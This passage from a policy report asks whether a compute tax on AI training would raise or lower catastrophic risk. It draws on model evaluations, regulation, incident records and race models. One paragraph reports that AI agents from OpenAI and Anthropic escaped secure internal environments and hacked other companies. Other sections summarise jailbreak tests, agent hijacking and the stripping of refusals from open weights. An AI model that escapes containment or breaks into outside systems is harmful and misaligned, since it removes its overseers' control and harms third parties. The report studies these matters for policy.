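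Outside assessors could in principle check what companies do. The Future of Life Institute found that outside testing was concentrated among the leading American companies, but that almost none of it was fully independent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay outside testers. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing of its model finished only after the model had been widely used inside the company, which is too late to help if the danger is that a model escapes control before release.

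### Tests of released models

Government laboratories have tested several Chinese models, which gives evidence that doesn't depend on what the developers publish. One example is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) when it came out in June 2026.

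The results were mixed. The model refused most of the 30 plainly malicious hacking requests CAISI sent it, even when testers used prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. It never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working exploits step by step without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models but less often than other Chinese ones. No publicly known attack hijacked it when it worked as an agent.

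The safety nonprofit SaferAI judged the same model more harshly. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking and biology tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. The two evaluations probably got different results because their tasks were worded differently. A government could therefore find a large or a small gap in care for the same model, depending on the test it chose.

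CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from the downloaded weights, but it tested the American models with the filters that their developers add for the public. This is a fair comparison for misuse, because an attacker can download GLM-5.2 too. It is a less fair measure of Z.ai's care, because Z.ai may run extra safeguards on its own service. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is even less useful for comparing care. It found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not stop the model from attempting cyberattacks, but the testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to compare abilities.

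The decision to publish a model's weights may matter more than any refusal rate. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer that publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that users can often strip out refusals. Chinese companies release more of their best models this way, but OpenAI has also published the weights of its gpt-oss models, whose downloads an earlier CAISI evaluation compared with those of Kimi K2 Thinking. Chinese developers also take some precautions. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards.

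Tests of ability help estimate h rather than care. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag for open models was six to ten months. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier across all subjects. Such lags lower k even if the developers are careless.

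Some government reports mix safety with other concerns. CAISI's 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's models were much easier to hijack than American ones. It also covered price, downloads and how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives (Digital Watch, *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*). Only the hijacking result has much to do with catastrophe. The US commerce secretary presented the evaluation as a test of "American vs. adversary AI" in a statement published by NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues in a November report that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. If so, the tests understate k, but the committee wants Americans to stop relying on Chinese models, so it isn't neutral.

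### Disclosed incidents

In AI, counts of accidents and near misses depend heavily on how many incidents each developer notices and publishes, even though they seem the closest thing to a direct measure of care. Suppose a home developer has 10 serious incidents in a year, notices 8 and publishes all 8. A foreign developer of the same size has 20, notices 5 and publishes one. The published counts would make the foreign developer look eight times as safe, although it is twice as dangerous.

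*OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in mid-2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. These two companies have the best scores in the AI Safety Index, so good scores don't prevent serious containment failures, and risk intensity at home is not negligible. The incidents are very weak evidence about k, because nobody knows how many similar cases other companies had, noticed or kept quiet.

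A lack of reports is just as hard to interpret. The index's reviewers found no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers at some of the lowest-scoring companies, but disagreed about what that meant. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that documented AI incidents are rising and that developers became less transparent in 2025, so the published record may be growing but becoming less complete.

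Compulsory reporting would mainly help compare companies under the same law. The US government began work on a federal system in October 2026, when a new body called the Super Intelligence Force met and assigned an official to set it up (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). American and Chinese counts would still come from different reporting systems.

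### What the law requires in each place

A government that judges the risk of training abroad by how strong the local rules are needs current information, because the rules have changed quickly. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) said that the United States and Britain had passed no regulation of frontier AI. A year later, three American states had passed such regulation.

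| Place | Main binding rules | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53, in force since January 2026: large developers publish a safety framework, including for internal use, and report critical incidents within 15 days | The company writes its own framework |
| New York | RAISE Act, from January 2027: developers with over $500 million in revenue publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Fines of at most $1 million for a first violation |
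| Illinois | SB 315, from January 2027: independent audits every year, starting in 2028 | No audits until 2028 |
| European Union | AI Act: developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure their models | Applies to models sold in the EU, wherever developers train them |
| China | Companies that offer generative AI to the public pass a security assessment and register their algorithms | Concentrates on content, and leaves out models that a company uses only for its own research |
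| Gulf states | Mostly voluntary guidance | Depends on the developer and on conditions that the US attaches to chip exports |

The details for New York and Illinois come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The fines are small for companies that can spend billions on a model. The federal government has no general law on frontier AI but has intervened case by case. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 it asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, and that it had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two of its models.

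Europe's rules are the strictest in the table on paper. A developer can comply by signing the EU's Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, and the European Commission was due to gain the power to fine developers in August 2026. An American company that moved a training run to Finland would therefore be training under stricter law than in Texas. But the company probably already sells its models in Europe, so the EU rules would apply either way, and the move would make little difference to how careful it is.

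Strict law also doesn't guarantee careful companies. Mistral, Europe's leading developer, came last in the index. Kraus (2025) recounts in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that France backed EU rules for general-purpose models in 2022 but opposed them in late 2023, after Mistral's founding. One of Mistral's co-founders, a former French minister, had warned that heavy compliance costs could kill the company. All governments, including the American one, have a reason to go easy on a national champion.

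Chinese companies have signed voluntary safety commitments, but one of the index's reviewers dismissed such pledges as generic. Chinese testers look for dangers beyond content. In July 2025, CAICT, a government-backed research institute, evaluated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated nine as medium risk and four as lower, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT anonymizes most of the results it publishes, so outsiders can't use them to compare companies.

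The Emirati company G42 has published a safety policy with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine developers whose policies have such thresholds, including G42, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. G42 has promised more than any of the Chinese companies in the index, though Stelling and colleagues found that it described its risk officer's role only vaguely.

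### Differences within one country

The best American company in the index scores 2.0 points above the worst, while the average American company scores only 1.1 points above the average foreign one. Tests of safeguards also show large gaps inside the United States. The research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to make each of four leading American models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and the estimates varied more than a hundredfold (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

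The next table shows k for different pairs of companies, assuming that each grade point in the index halves the risk.

| Company that cancels a run | Company that adds one | k |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | DeepSeek | 4.6 |
| Anthropic | xAI | 4.0 |
| OpenAI | Alibaba Cloud | 2.7 |
| xAI | Z.ai | 0.9 |
| Mistral | OpenAI | 0.3 |

Moving a run from Anthropic to xAI raises risk almost as much as moving it to DeepSeek, even though the run stays in the United States. If the tax mainly stopped xAI's runs and Z.ai replaced them, the move abroad would slightly lower risk.

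The last row applies to a tax in France or across the EU. If Mistral trained less and OpenAI trained more, k would be about 0.3, and the tax would lower total risk unless OpenAI added more than three units of training for each one Mistral gave up. A tax shifts training to less careful developers only when the taxing country's own developers are more careful than those abroad. This is truer of the United States than of most places because it has the three highest-scoring companies, although it also has xAI, which scores lower.

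### A range for k

A government that wanted its own estimate could start by listing the companies most likely to cancel runs and those most likely to add them, and use their averages instead of national ones. It could then treat misuse of released models separately from loss of control inside the company, because a developer can be good at preventing one and poor at the other. The two combine as

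k = a × (w_M·k_M + w_L·k_L)

Here w_M and w_L are the shares of home risk that come from misuse and from loss of control. The terms k_M and k_L are the ratios of foreign to home risk from each source, counting only differences in care. The factor a is h abroad divided by h at home, which is below 1 if foreign developers get less dangerous capability from each unit of compute.

The table below applies this to a US tax. The even split of home risk between misuse and loss of control is a guess.

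| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse ratio, k_M | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Loss-of-control ratio, k_L | 1.2 | 2.2 | 14 |
| Capability factor, a | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Resulting k | 0.55 | 2.7 | 17 |

The misuse figures assume that foreign rivals publish their weights, so a skilled attacker can remove every safeguard. The value of k_M is 1 if home safeguards stop no skilled attackers, 5 if they stop 80 percent, and 20 if they stop 95 percent. The loss-of-control figures come from the index-score conversions above. The capability factor reflects the four-to-eight-month lag of Chinese models, which matters more if most of the danger comes from the most capable models.

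The high estimate is about 30 times the low one. The middle estimate is close to the 3 in the worked example, but slightly different inputs would have given 2 or 5. Varying only the misuse ratio moves the middle estimate between 1.2 and 8.3, and varying only the loss-of-control ratio moves it between 2.3 and 7.1. Both ratios depend on how well domestic developers' precautions work, so studying foreign companies alone would not narrow the range much. A government would learn more by measuring how often skilled attackers defeat its own developers' safeguards and whether those developers can contain their agents. It should also test every country's models in the same way, as *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) did with seven American and Chinese models.

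The range of k is wide enough to change the conclusion about the tax. The next table gives the risk leakage for each value of k in the earlier cases of activity leakage, which were estimated for a US tax of about 20 percent. It assumes that home developers that train abroad are as careful as before.

| Case | k = 0.55 | k = 2.7 | k = 17 | Tax raises total risk if k is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
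| Little moves | 10% | 10% | 10% | never |
| Middle case | 36% | 57% | 200% | 7 |
| Much relocation, strong rivals | 69% | 103% | 332% | 2.5 |
| Little relocation, strong rivals | 30% | 107% | 622% | 2.5 |

k doesn't matter if rivals add no training. If they respond strongly, the tipping point is 2.5, which is too close to the middle estimate of 2.7 to tell from current evidence whether the tax raises or lowers total risk.

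## Would the tax make developers more careful or less?

Economic models differ on whether a tax would make developers more or less careful, and nobody has measured the effect, which could determine whether the tax works. In the worked example, risk leakage is 120 percent if care stays the same, 83 percent if the tax makes home developers 5 percent less dangerous per unit of training, and 171 percent if it makes foreign developers 5 percent more dangerous.

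### Why small changes in care matter

In the worked example, the tax removes 100 units of training at home and adds 40 abroad. A change in care affects all the training that remains, which is 900 units at home and 340 abroad. Effective risk leakage counts both kinds of change:

effective risk leakage = (ρ_F·I + a·A_F) ÷ (ρ_H·D + b·A_H)

Here a is the rise in risk intensity abroad, b is the fall in risk intensity at home, and A_F and A_H are the amounts of training abroad and at home after the tax. If home intensity drops from 1 to 0.95, risk at home falls by 100 + 0.05 × 900, or 145, and leakage is 120 ÷ 145, or about 83%. If foreign intensity rises from 3 to 3.15, risk abroad rises by 120 + 0.15 × 340, or 171.

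| Change in risk per unit of training | Home risk | Foreign risk | Total risk | Effective risk leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 1,020 | 1,920 | 120% |
| Home 5 percent lower | 855 | 1,020 | 1,875 | 83% |
| Abroad 5 percent higher | 900 | 1,071 | 1,971 | 171% |
| Home 5 percent lower, abroad 5 percent higher | 855 | 1,071 | 1,926 | 118% |
| Home 5 percent higher | 945 | 1,020 | 1,965 | 218% |

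Total risk was 1,900 before the tax, so a 2.2 percent improvement at home would be enough to stop it rising. Small changes can also cancel the benefit of a tax that lowers risk. In the middle case of the estimates by route, where home developers move 30 units abroad and rivals add 10, total risk falls to 1,860. A 4.3 percent increase in rivals' risk per unit would bring it back to 1,900.

### A model of safety and performance

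A developer has to divide its computing power between making a model more capable and making it safe. *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes this as a choice between a better chance of winning the race and a lower risk of disaster. The safety-performance tradeoff is the extent to which putting more resources into a system's capability makes the system harder to keep safe.

Jensen and colleagues built a model of this choice and used it to study what happens when the price of compute changes. Each developer i buys compute and splits it into an amount X_s for safety and an amount X_p for performance. These produce performance p and safety s:

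p = B × X_p^β
s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Odds that the developer does not cause a disaster | 4 means 4 to 1, an 80 percent chance |
| A, B | How much safety and performance the developer gets from its compute | Doubling B doubles performance |
| α | Percentage rise in s from 1 percent more safety compute | At 0.5, four times the compute doubles s |
| β | Percentage rise in p from 1 percent more performance compute | At 0.5, four times the compute doubles p |
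| θ | Percentage fall in s from 1 percent more performance | At 1, doubling performance halves s |

θ measures the strength of the tradeoff. It can be close to zero or negative when customers reject unsafe products. Jensen and colleagues give the example of driverless cars, which few people would buy if they drove well only some of the time.

A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance, so developers with performance of 6 and 4 win with chances of 60 and 40 percent. If developers can each cause a disaster independently, developer i tries to maximize

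u_i = σ·q_i − (1 − σ)·d_i − r·(X_s + X_p)

where q_i is its chance of winning, σ is the chance that nobody causes a disaster, and r is the price of compute. The winner's prize is worth 1. A disaster wipes out the prize and costs every developer an amount d_i, whoever caused it. In the other version of the model, only the winner can cause a disaster.

Each developer picks its two amounts of compute while taking the others' choices as given. Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model with algebra, so they used a computer program that adjusts each developer's choices in turn until no developer can do better by changing its own.

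### What a higher price does

If every developer is identical and the price of compute rises for all of them, a safe outcome becomes more likely only if θ > α/β. The two production functions combine into

s = (A ÷ B^θ) × X_s^α × X_p^(−θβ)

If a developer multiplies its compute for both safety and performance by c, s changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). A higher price makes developers buy less compute, so c is below 1. Cutting safety compute lowers s and cutting performance raises it, so s rises overall when θβ is greater than α.

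There is little evidence on the size of these parameters. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues in which models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they got bigger. That suggests that α and β are about equal, and so that θ has to be above 1. But making a chatbot harmless is much easier than preventing a catastrophe, and the comparison gives no value for θ.

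Even if θ is above 1, the tax may not lower total risk. Suppose that home developers in the worked example cut both their training and their safety compute by 10 percent, and that α and β are both 0.5. When the chance of a disaster is small, it is close to 1/s, so home risk after the tax is about 1,000 × 0.9^(θβ − α). The table assumes that foreign care does not change.

| θ | Home risk after the tax | Total risk | Effective risk leakage |
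|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,027 | 2,047 | undefined, as risk rises on both sides |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,020 | undefined, as home risk does not fall |
| 2 | 949 | 1,969 | 234% |
| 3 | 900 | 1,920 | 120% |
| 4 | 854 | 1,874 | 82% |

The original example, in which risk per unit of training stays the same, corresponds to θ = 3. When θ is between 1 and 3, home risk falls more slowly than home training, so each remaining unit of training is more dangerous. The tax lowers total risk only if θ is above about 3.4, and the 5 percent improvement in home care corresponds to a θ of about 4.

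These thresholds are probably too high for a tax on training alone, because the price in the model applies to all compute. If home developers cut only the compute they use for performance, not safety, the tax would lower total risk once θ exceeded about 2.4. A later section covers taxes designed to reward care.

### Helping one developer and not another

Jensen and colleagues also let the price differ between developers. They describe the differences as subsidies, which a cloud provider or a government might give to one company.

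A large enough subsidy to one developer makes a safe outcome almost certain, provided that developers lose something in a disaster. Once its competitors have no real chance of winning, the subsidized developer can spend its cheap compute on safety instead of performance. But when θ is not too low, a small subsidy lowers safety, for much the same reason that a general price cut does. The result for large subsidies also assumes that developers value performance only as a means of winning. If they value more capable AI for its own sake, the subsidized developer may keep pushing for performance even when its competitors can no longer catch up.

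In one set of cases, one developer gets twice as much performance from the same compute, and the subsidy halves the recipient's price of compute. The safest choice depends on θ. When θ is moderately high, it is safest to help the more productive developer, because its lead grows and it can take more care. Helping the weaker developer narrows the gap, and both then take less care in order to win. At still higher values of θ, it is safest to subsidize nobody. When θ is low and each developer can cause a disaster, it is better to help the weaker developer, because it would take less care if its rival's lead grew.

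Developers can also differ in caution, which Jensen and colleagues define in two ways. One is a belief about how hard safety is. Suppose the true value of A is 10, and a higher A makes safety easier. One developer knows the true value and the other overestimates it. If the second developer is wildly overconfident, it is better to help the first. If the second is only somewhat overconfident, helping the second can be safer. This result holds only when the winner alone can cause a disaster.

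The other kind of caution is a greater fear of disaster, a higher d. Here it is often better to subsidize the less fearful developer, because it then has less reason to cut corners and the more fearful one doesn't respond by becoming reckless. If the more fearful developer gets the subsidy, its rival cuts corners to keep up, and the fearful developer may not be able to make up for that by being more careful. In one example where one developer fears disaster twice as much as the other, subsidizing the less fearful one is better at every value of θ. With safety compute ten times as productive and performance compute half as productive, subsidizing the more fearful one is better when θ is high.

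Fear of catastrophe may have even less influence in a model of release timing. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the catastrophe cancels out of each developer's decision about when to release a system, because it appears in every developer's payoff. A developer that expects a rival to release an equally dangerous system gains no protection by waiting. Fear does matter in the model by Jensen and colleagues, because a developer can lower the chance of disaster by spending more on safety.

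### Is a tax at home a subsidy abroad?

A tax on home developers alone gives foreign developers an advantage, much as a subsidy to them would. If compute costs 1 everywhere, a tax that doubles the home price leaves home developers paying 2 and foreign developers paying 1. A subsidy that halves the foreign price instead leaves home developers paying 1 and foreign developers paying 0.5. In both cases, home developers pay twice as much as their rivals.

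On this reading, the results about subsidies are a warning for the United States, whose leading developers are more productive than their foreign rivals and, by most available measures, more careful. If θ is fairly high, a tax that narrows their lead could make both sides less careful. This is the most plausible way to reach the case of 171 percent leakage. But the results on fear suggest that if foreign developers worry less about disaster, giving them an advantage may make them less reckless.

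A tax on the domestic developer differs from a subsidy to its foreign rival because it also makes compute more expensive overall. Raising the domestic price from 1 to 2 while the foreign price stays at 1 is the same as halving the foreign price and then doubling both. The doubling is a general price rise, which improves safety if θ is high enough. Even a prohibitive tax would not produce the near-certain safety of a very large subsidy, because the foreign developer, although it would have no serious rival, would still pay the full price for its safety compute.

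If the developers start out identical, we can work out which effect is larger for a small tax. Taxing either one has the same effect, so taxing one must have half the effect of taxing both. When θ > α/β, a small tax on one developer therefore improves safety and a small subsidy to its rival makes safety worse, even though both policies favor the rival.

The next table shows a numerical solution of the model for two identical developers, with α, β and d all set to 0.5. Each starts with a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, and the home developer then pays a 20 percent tax on its compute.

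| Chance of causing a disaster | Before the tax | After, if θ = 0.5 | After, if θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home developer | 5.00% | 5.19% | 4.85% |
| Foreign developer | 5.00% | 4.96% | 4.96% |
| At least one of them | 9.75% | 9.89% | 9.56% |

The foreign developer becomes very slightly more careful in both cases, because it now has a better chance of winning a prize that a disaster would destroy. A large fall in care abroad would have to come from differences between the developers.

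### Limits of the model

Jensen and colleagues tested their main claims numerically and did not prove them. They solved the model for a finite set of parameter values, concentrating on the ones they thought most likely, and accepted a claim if it held at every point they tried. They describe the claims as robust observations about how the model behaves. The results for unequal developers involve many parameters, so the search could easily have missed an exception.

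Developers in the model can't enter the race or fully leave it, which is a serious gap for a unilateral tax because relocation means leaving one place and entering another. A home developer that trains in Finland to avoid the tax pays the old price and has no reason to become more or less careful. The model also gives strange results for developers that shrink a lot. If θ is below α/β, a developer that keeps cutting both kinds of compute becomes almost certain to cause a disaster, although a company with hardly any chips could not train anything dangerous.

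Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms release AI systems whose safety is uncertain. Firms may rush to be first and release too early, and this is more likely the more alike their technologies are. They may also hold back to learn from what happens to their rivals. If a tax delayed home developers, they could learn from mistakes abroad, as long as those mistakes were small enough to survive.

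*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes race models more generally. Most of them assume that the winner takes everything, but open and commercial AI models already coexist and serve different customers. Race models also leave out users, who may refuse to adopt systems they don't trust. Both points suggest that a taxed developer might fall somewhat behind its rivals without cutting back on safety to catch up.

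### Close races and clear leads

The winner-only race model goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, there is a 20 percent chance of disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't care who succeeds to 1 if a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

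When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the lead is 0.4 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 1, the second team could win with a level just under 0.6. Winning would be worth almost 0.6 to the second team and letting the leader win only 0.5, so it would cut corners. If the leader chose 0.8, the second team would have to go below 0.4 to win. Letting the leader win would also be worth 0.4, so the second team would gain nothing by competing.

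Now suppose the home team has a capability of 1, the foreign team has 0.6, and a tax lowers home capability.

| Loss of home capability | Leader and size of lead | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | Home, 0.4 | 20% |
| 0.1 | Home, 0.3 | 40% |
| 0.3 | Home, 0.1 | 80% |
| 0.6 | Foreign, 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.9 | Foreign, 0.5 | 0% |

A tax is most dangerous when it brings the two teams level. A tax in a country that is already behind, such as France, would widen the foreign leader's lead and make disaster less likely. But the model assumes the teams are equally cautious by nature, with no difference in k. If a foreign leader would be careless even with a long lead, the bottom rows understate the risk of disaster.

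The few experiments that test this idea used simple games. *Humans Are More Diverse* reproduces one by Domingos and Han, in which two players run competing companies and choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Unsafe development earns 1.4 points more per round whatever the other player does, but each unsafe choice raises the chance that the winner suffers a setback at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind leads players to choose unsafe development more often. If companies behave like these players, a tax would make home developers less careful as they lose ground and foreign developers more careful as they gain it.

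A setback in the game hurts only the player who suffers it, so it resembles a failed product more than a catastrophe that hurts everyone. The players were also not executives with billions of dollars at stake. AI models can't stand in for them either, since *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that leading language models followed more extreme strategies in these races than people did.

A developer that falls behind may also be less willing to stop. In the main restrained equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader may pause and wait for safety research. A tax that turned the home leader into a follower would take away its reason to pause. The foreign developer could then pause instead, if it were careful enough.

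A compute tax would also require developers to report how much compute they use, which could help rivals learn more about each other. Economists disagree about whether that would help. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with two teams, enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if nobody knows any team's capability and 67 percent if everybody does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion for firms that can stop for good. If each firm can see at once that the other has stopped, both stop before the risk gets too high. If they find out slowly, neither may ever stop. Finding out faster can also do harm when firms only partly trust each other, because each is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

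### Money, competitors and safety research

A tax leaves developers with less money, and whether that makes them more or less careful may depend on how many competitors they have. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When there are more firms, a larger share goes to speed. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on the number of firms.

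When there are few firms, extra resources can lower the risk because each firm can do more safety work and still move faster. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda as saying that the answer "isn't always to tax or restrict resources". Above a critical number of firms, a tax on resources would instead reduce the risk. At that point firms race even though they expect advanced AI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt them anyway.

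The handful of frontier developers might be fewer than the critical number. But that number depends on how much firms stand to gain and how dangerous the technology is, and nobody knows either figure. A tax could also change the number of firms, reducing competition if it drove out a weak home developer or increasing it if it helped a new foreign developer start.

Developers may also offset some of any improvement in care by speeding up. In Gan's model of three competing labs, raising every lab's share of compute for safety research from 5 to 25 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent. The labs respond to the lower danger by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent, which makes the gain smaller than it would be at their original speed. When Gan instead makes safety research more productive, the faster race cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain. If home developers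 in the worked example lost 30 percent of their 5 percent improvement in this way, leakage would be 91 percent instead of 83.

### When developers disagree about the risk

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a corrective tax fails when developers have different beliefs about the harm they may cause and the regulator can't observe those beliefs. In their model, a developer can release an AI system to everyone or test it first on a small group of users, and is more optimistic about the danger than the rest of society.

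Suppose the government charges developers for whatever harm their systems turn out to cause. If society expects a system to do $100 million of harm but its developer expects $20 million, the developer will act as if the tax were $20 million. The government could correct for this by charging five times the harm. But a developer that already expected $100 million of harm would then expect a bill of $500 million and might cancel a system worth releasing. The right rate depends on how much harm each developer expects, which only that developer knows.

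Guerreiro and colleagues propose instead that a regulator first decide whether to allow a system's release or require a limited test, and then use the test results to decide whether the system can go to everyone. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. They contrast their proposal with a 2025 paper by Gans, in which taxes set in advance achieve the best outcome, but whose model has no hidden differences in belief.

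Their model covers the release of finished systems, so it applies only loosely to a tax on training. A developer knows exactly how much a compute tax will cost it, whatever it believes about danger, but those beliefs still affect whether it goes ahead. Suppose two home developers each expect to earn $100 million from a training run, before subtracting the cost they expect to bear from accidents. The cautious one puts that cost at $30 million and the optimist puts it at $5 million. With a tax of $80 million, the cautious developer cancels its run, which is worth only $70 million to it before tax, while the optimist goes ahead because its run is worth $95 million.

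If the optimists are also the less careful developers, the tax cancels the safer training runs at home. In the worked example, if the 100 canceled units had a risk intensity of 0.5 instead of 1, home risk would fall by only 50 and risk leakage would be 240 percent, even though no developer had changed its practices.

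## Does slowing one country's developers slow the others?

A tax that slowed American developers would probably slow Chinese ones too, but by less and only after a delay, so the gap between them would shrink. People who think restraint backfires worry about the shrinking gap. Their critics reply that followers copy leaders, so a slower leader gives them less to copy. If this effect were strong enough, leakage would be negative, meaning the tax would reduce training or risk abroad as well as at home.

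### Why companies won't pause alone

The argument against restraint is that careless developers take the lead when careful ones slow down. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress in 2023 that pausing American AI development would only hand power to adversaries with different values.

Anthropic has since written similar reasoning into its safety policy. The original policy committed the company to pause if it could not adequately safeguard its models before they reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A February 2026 rewrite dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider says that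 earlier versions had always let the company drop key commitments if other developers did not match them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, gives two reasons for not pausing alone. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic accepts that this situation has not yet arisen. Its promises to delay now depend on what its competitors do:

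| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | To delay until it matches them |
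| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A careless competitor is close behind | Nothing specific, though it would strongly consider a pause |

OpenAI adopted a similar provision in 2025. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reports that the company may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety framework.

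These are reasons for one company not to pause while its nearest rivals carry on. Anthropic's nearest rivals are American, so a US tax would slow them too. The nearest rivals outside the tax are Chinese and further behind. The companies accept that pausing alone differs from slowing down together under regulation. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind think no single company can slow down without regulation, and OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety rules. Their reasons for not pausing alone are therefore partly an argument for a national policy.

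The same objection arises between countries, with China as the rival instead of another company. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the US government has rejected strict international caps on frontier models because it expects authoritarian rivals to ignore them, while China opposes any framework that might limit its progress.

### What followers copy from leaders

Followers learn from leaders in at least four ways, and a slower leader affects each of them differently.

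- **Distillation.** A developer trains its model on answers from a stronger one. This depends directly on the leader's newest models, so if the leader releases them later, the follower has a weaker teacher in the meantime.
- **Published methods and models.** In 2023, developers released about 66 percent of new foundation models (large general-purpose models) openly, up from 44 percent the year before. A slower leader has fewer new methods to publish, but followers keep everything already in circulation.
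- **Staff.** Researchers take their skills with them when they change employers. In 2022, 47 percent of top AI researchers had done their first degree in China. A tax that cut jobs at home could speed up this movement.
- **Proof that something works.** OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024 without publishing how it trained it. The Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model by January 2025. Knowing that an approach works saves a follower from paying for all the ones that don't.

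The figures for models and researchers come from *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, which also describes leaks and security breaches as other ways progress spreads from the leader to followers. But followers make some progress independently of the leader, through better chips and their own research. DeepSeek got its results partly by using restricted chips more efficiently.

A simple model shows how copying and independent progress combine. Measure capability in months of progress at the leader's original pace, so that the leader gains 1 month of capability per month. The follower's speed is

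follower's speed = own speed + c × gap

The follower's own speed is how fast it would advance with nothing to copy. The gap is how many months it is behind the leader, and c is how quickly it absorbs what the leader already knows. Suppose the gap has settled at seven months, with both developers moving at a speed of 1. If the follower's own speed is 0.6, copying must supply the other 0.4, so c is 0.4 ÷ 7, or about 0.057. A tax then slows the leader to 0.9.

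| Follower's own speed | Its speed after a year | Gap after a year | Eventual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.93 | 6.3 months | 6.0 months |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 6.1 months | 5.3 months |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 5.9 months | 0 |

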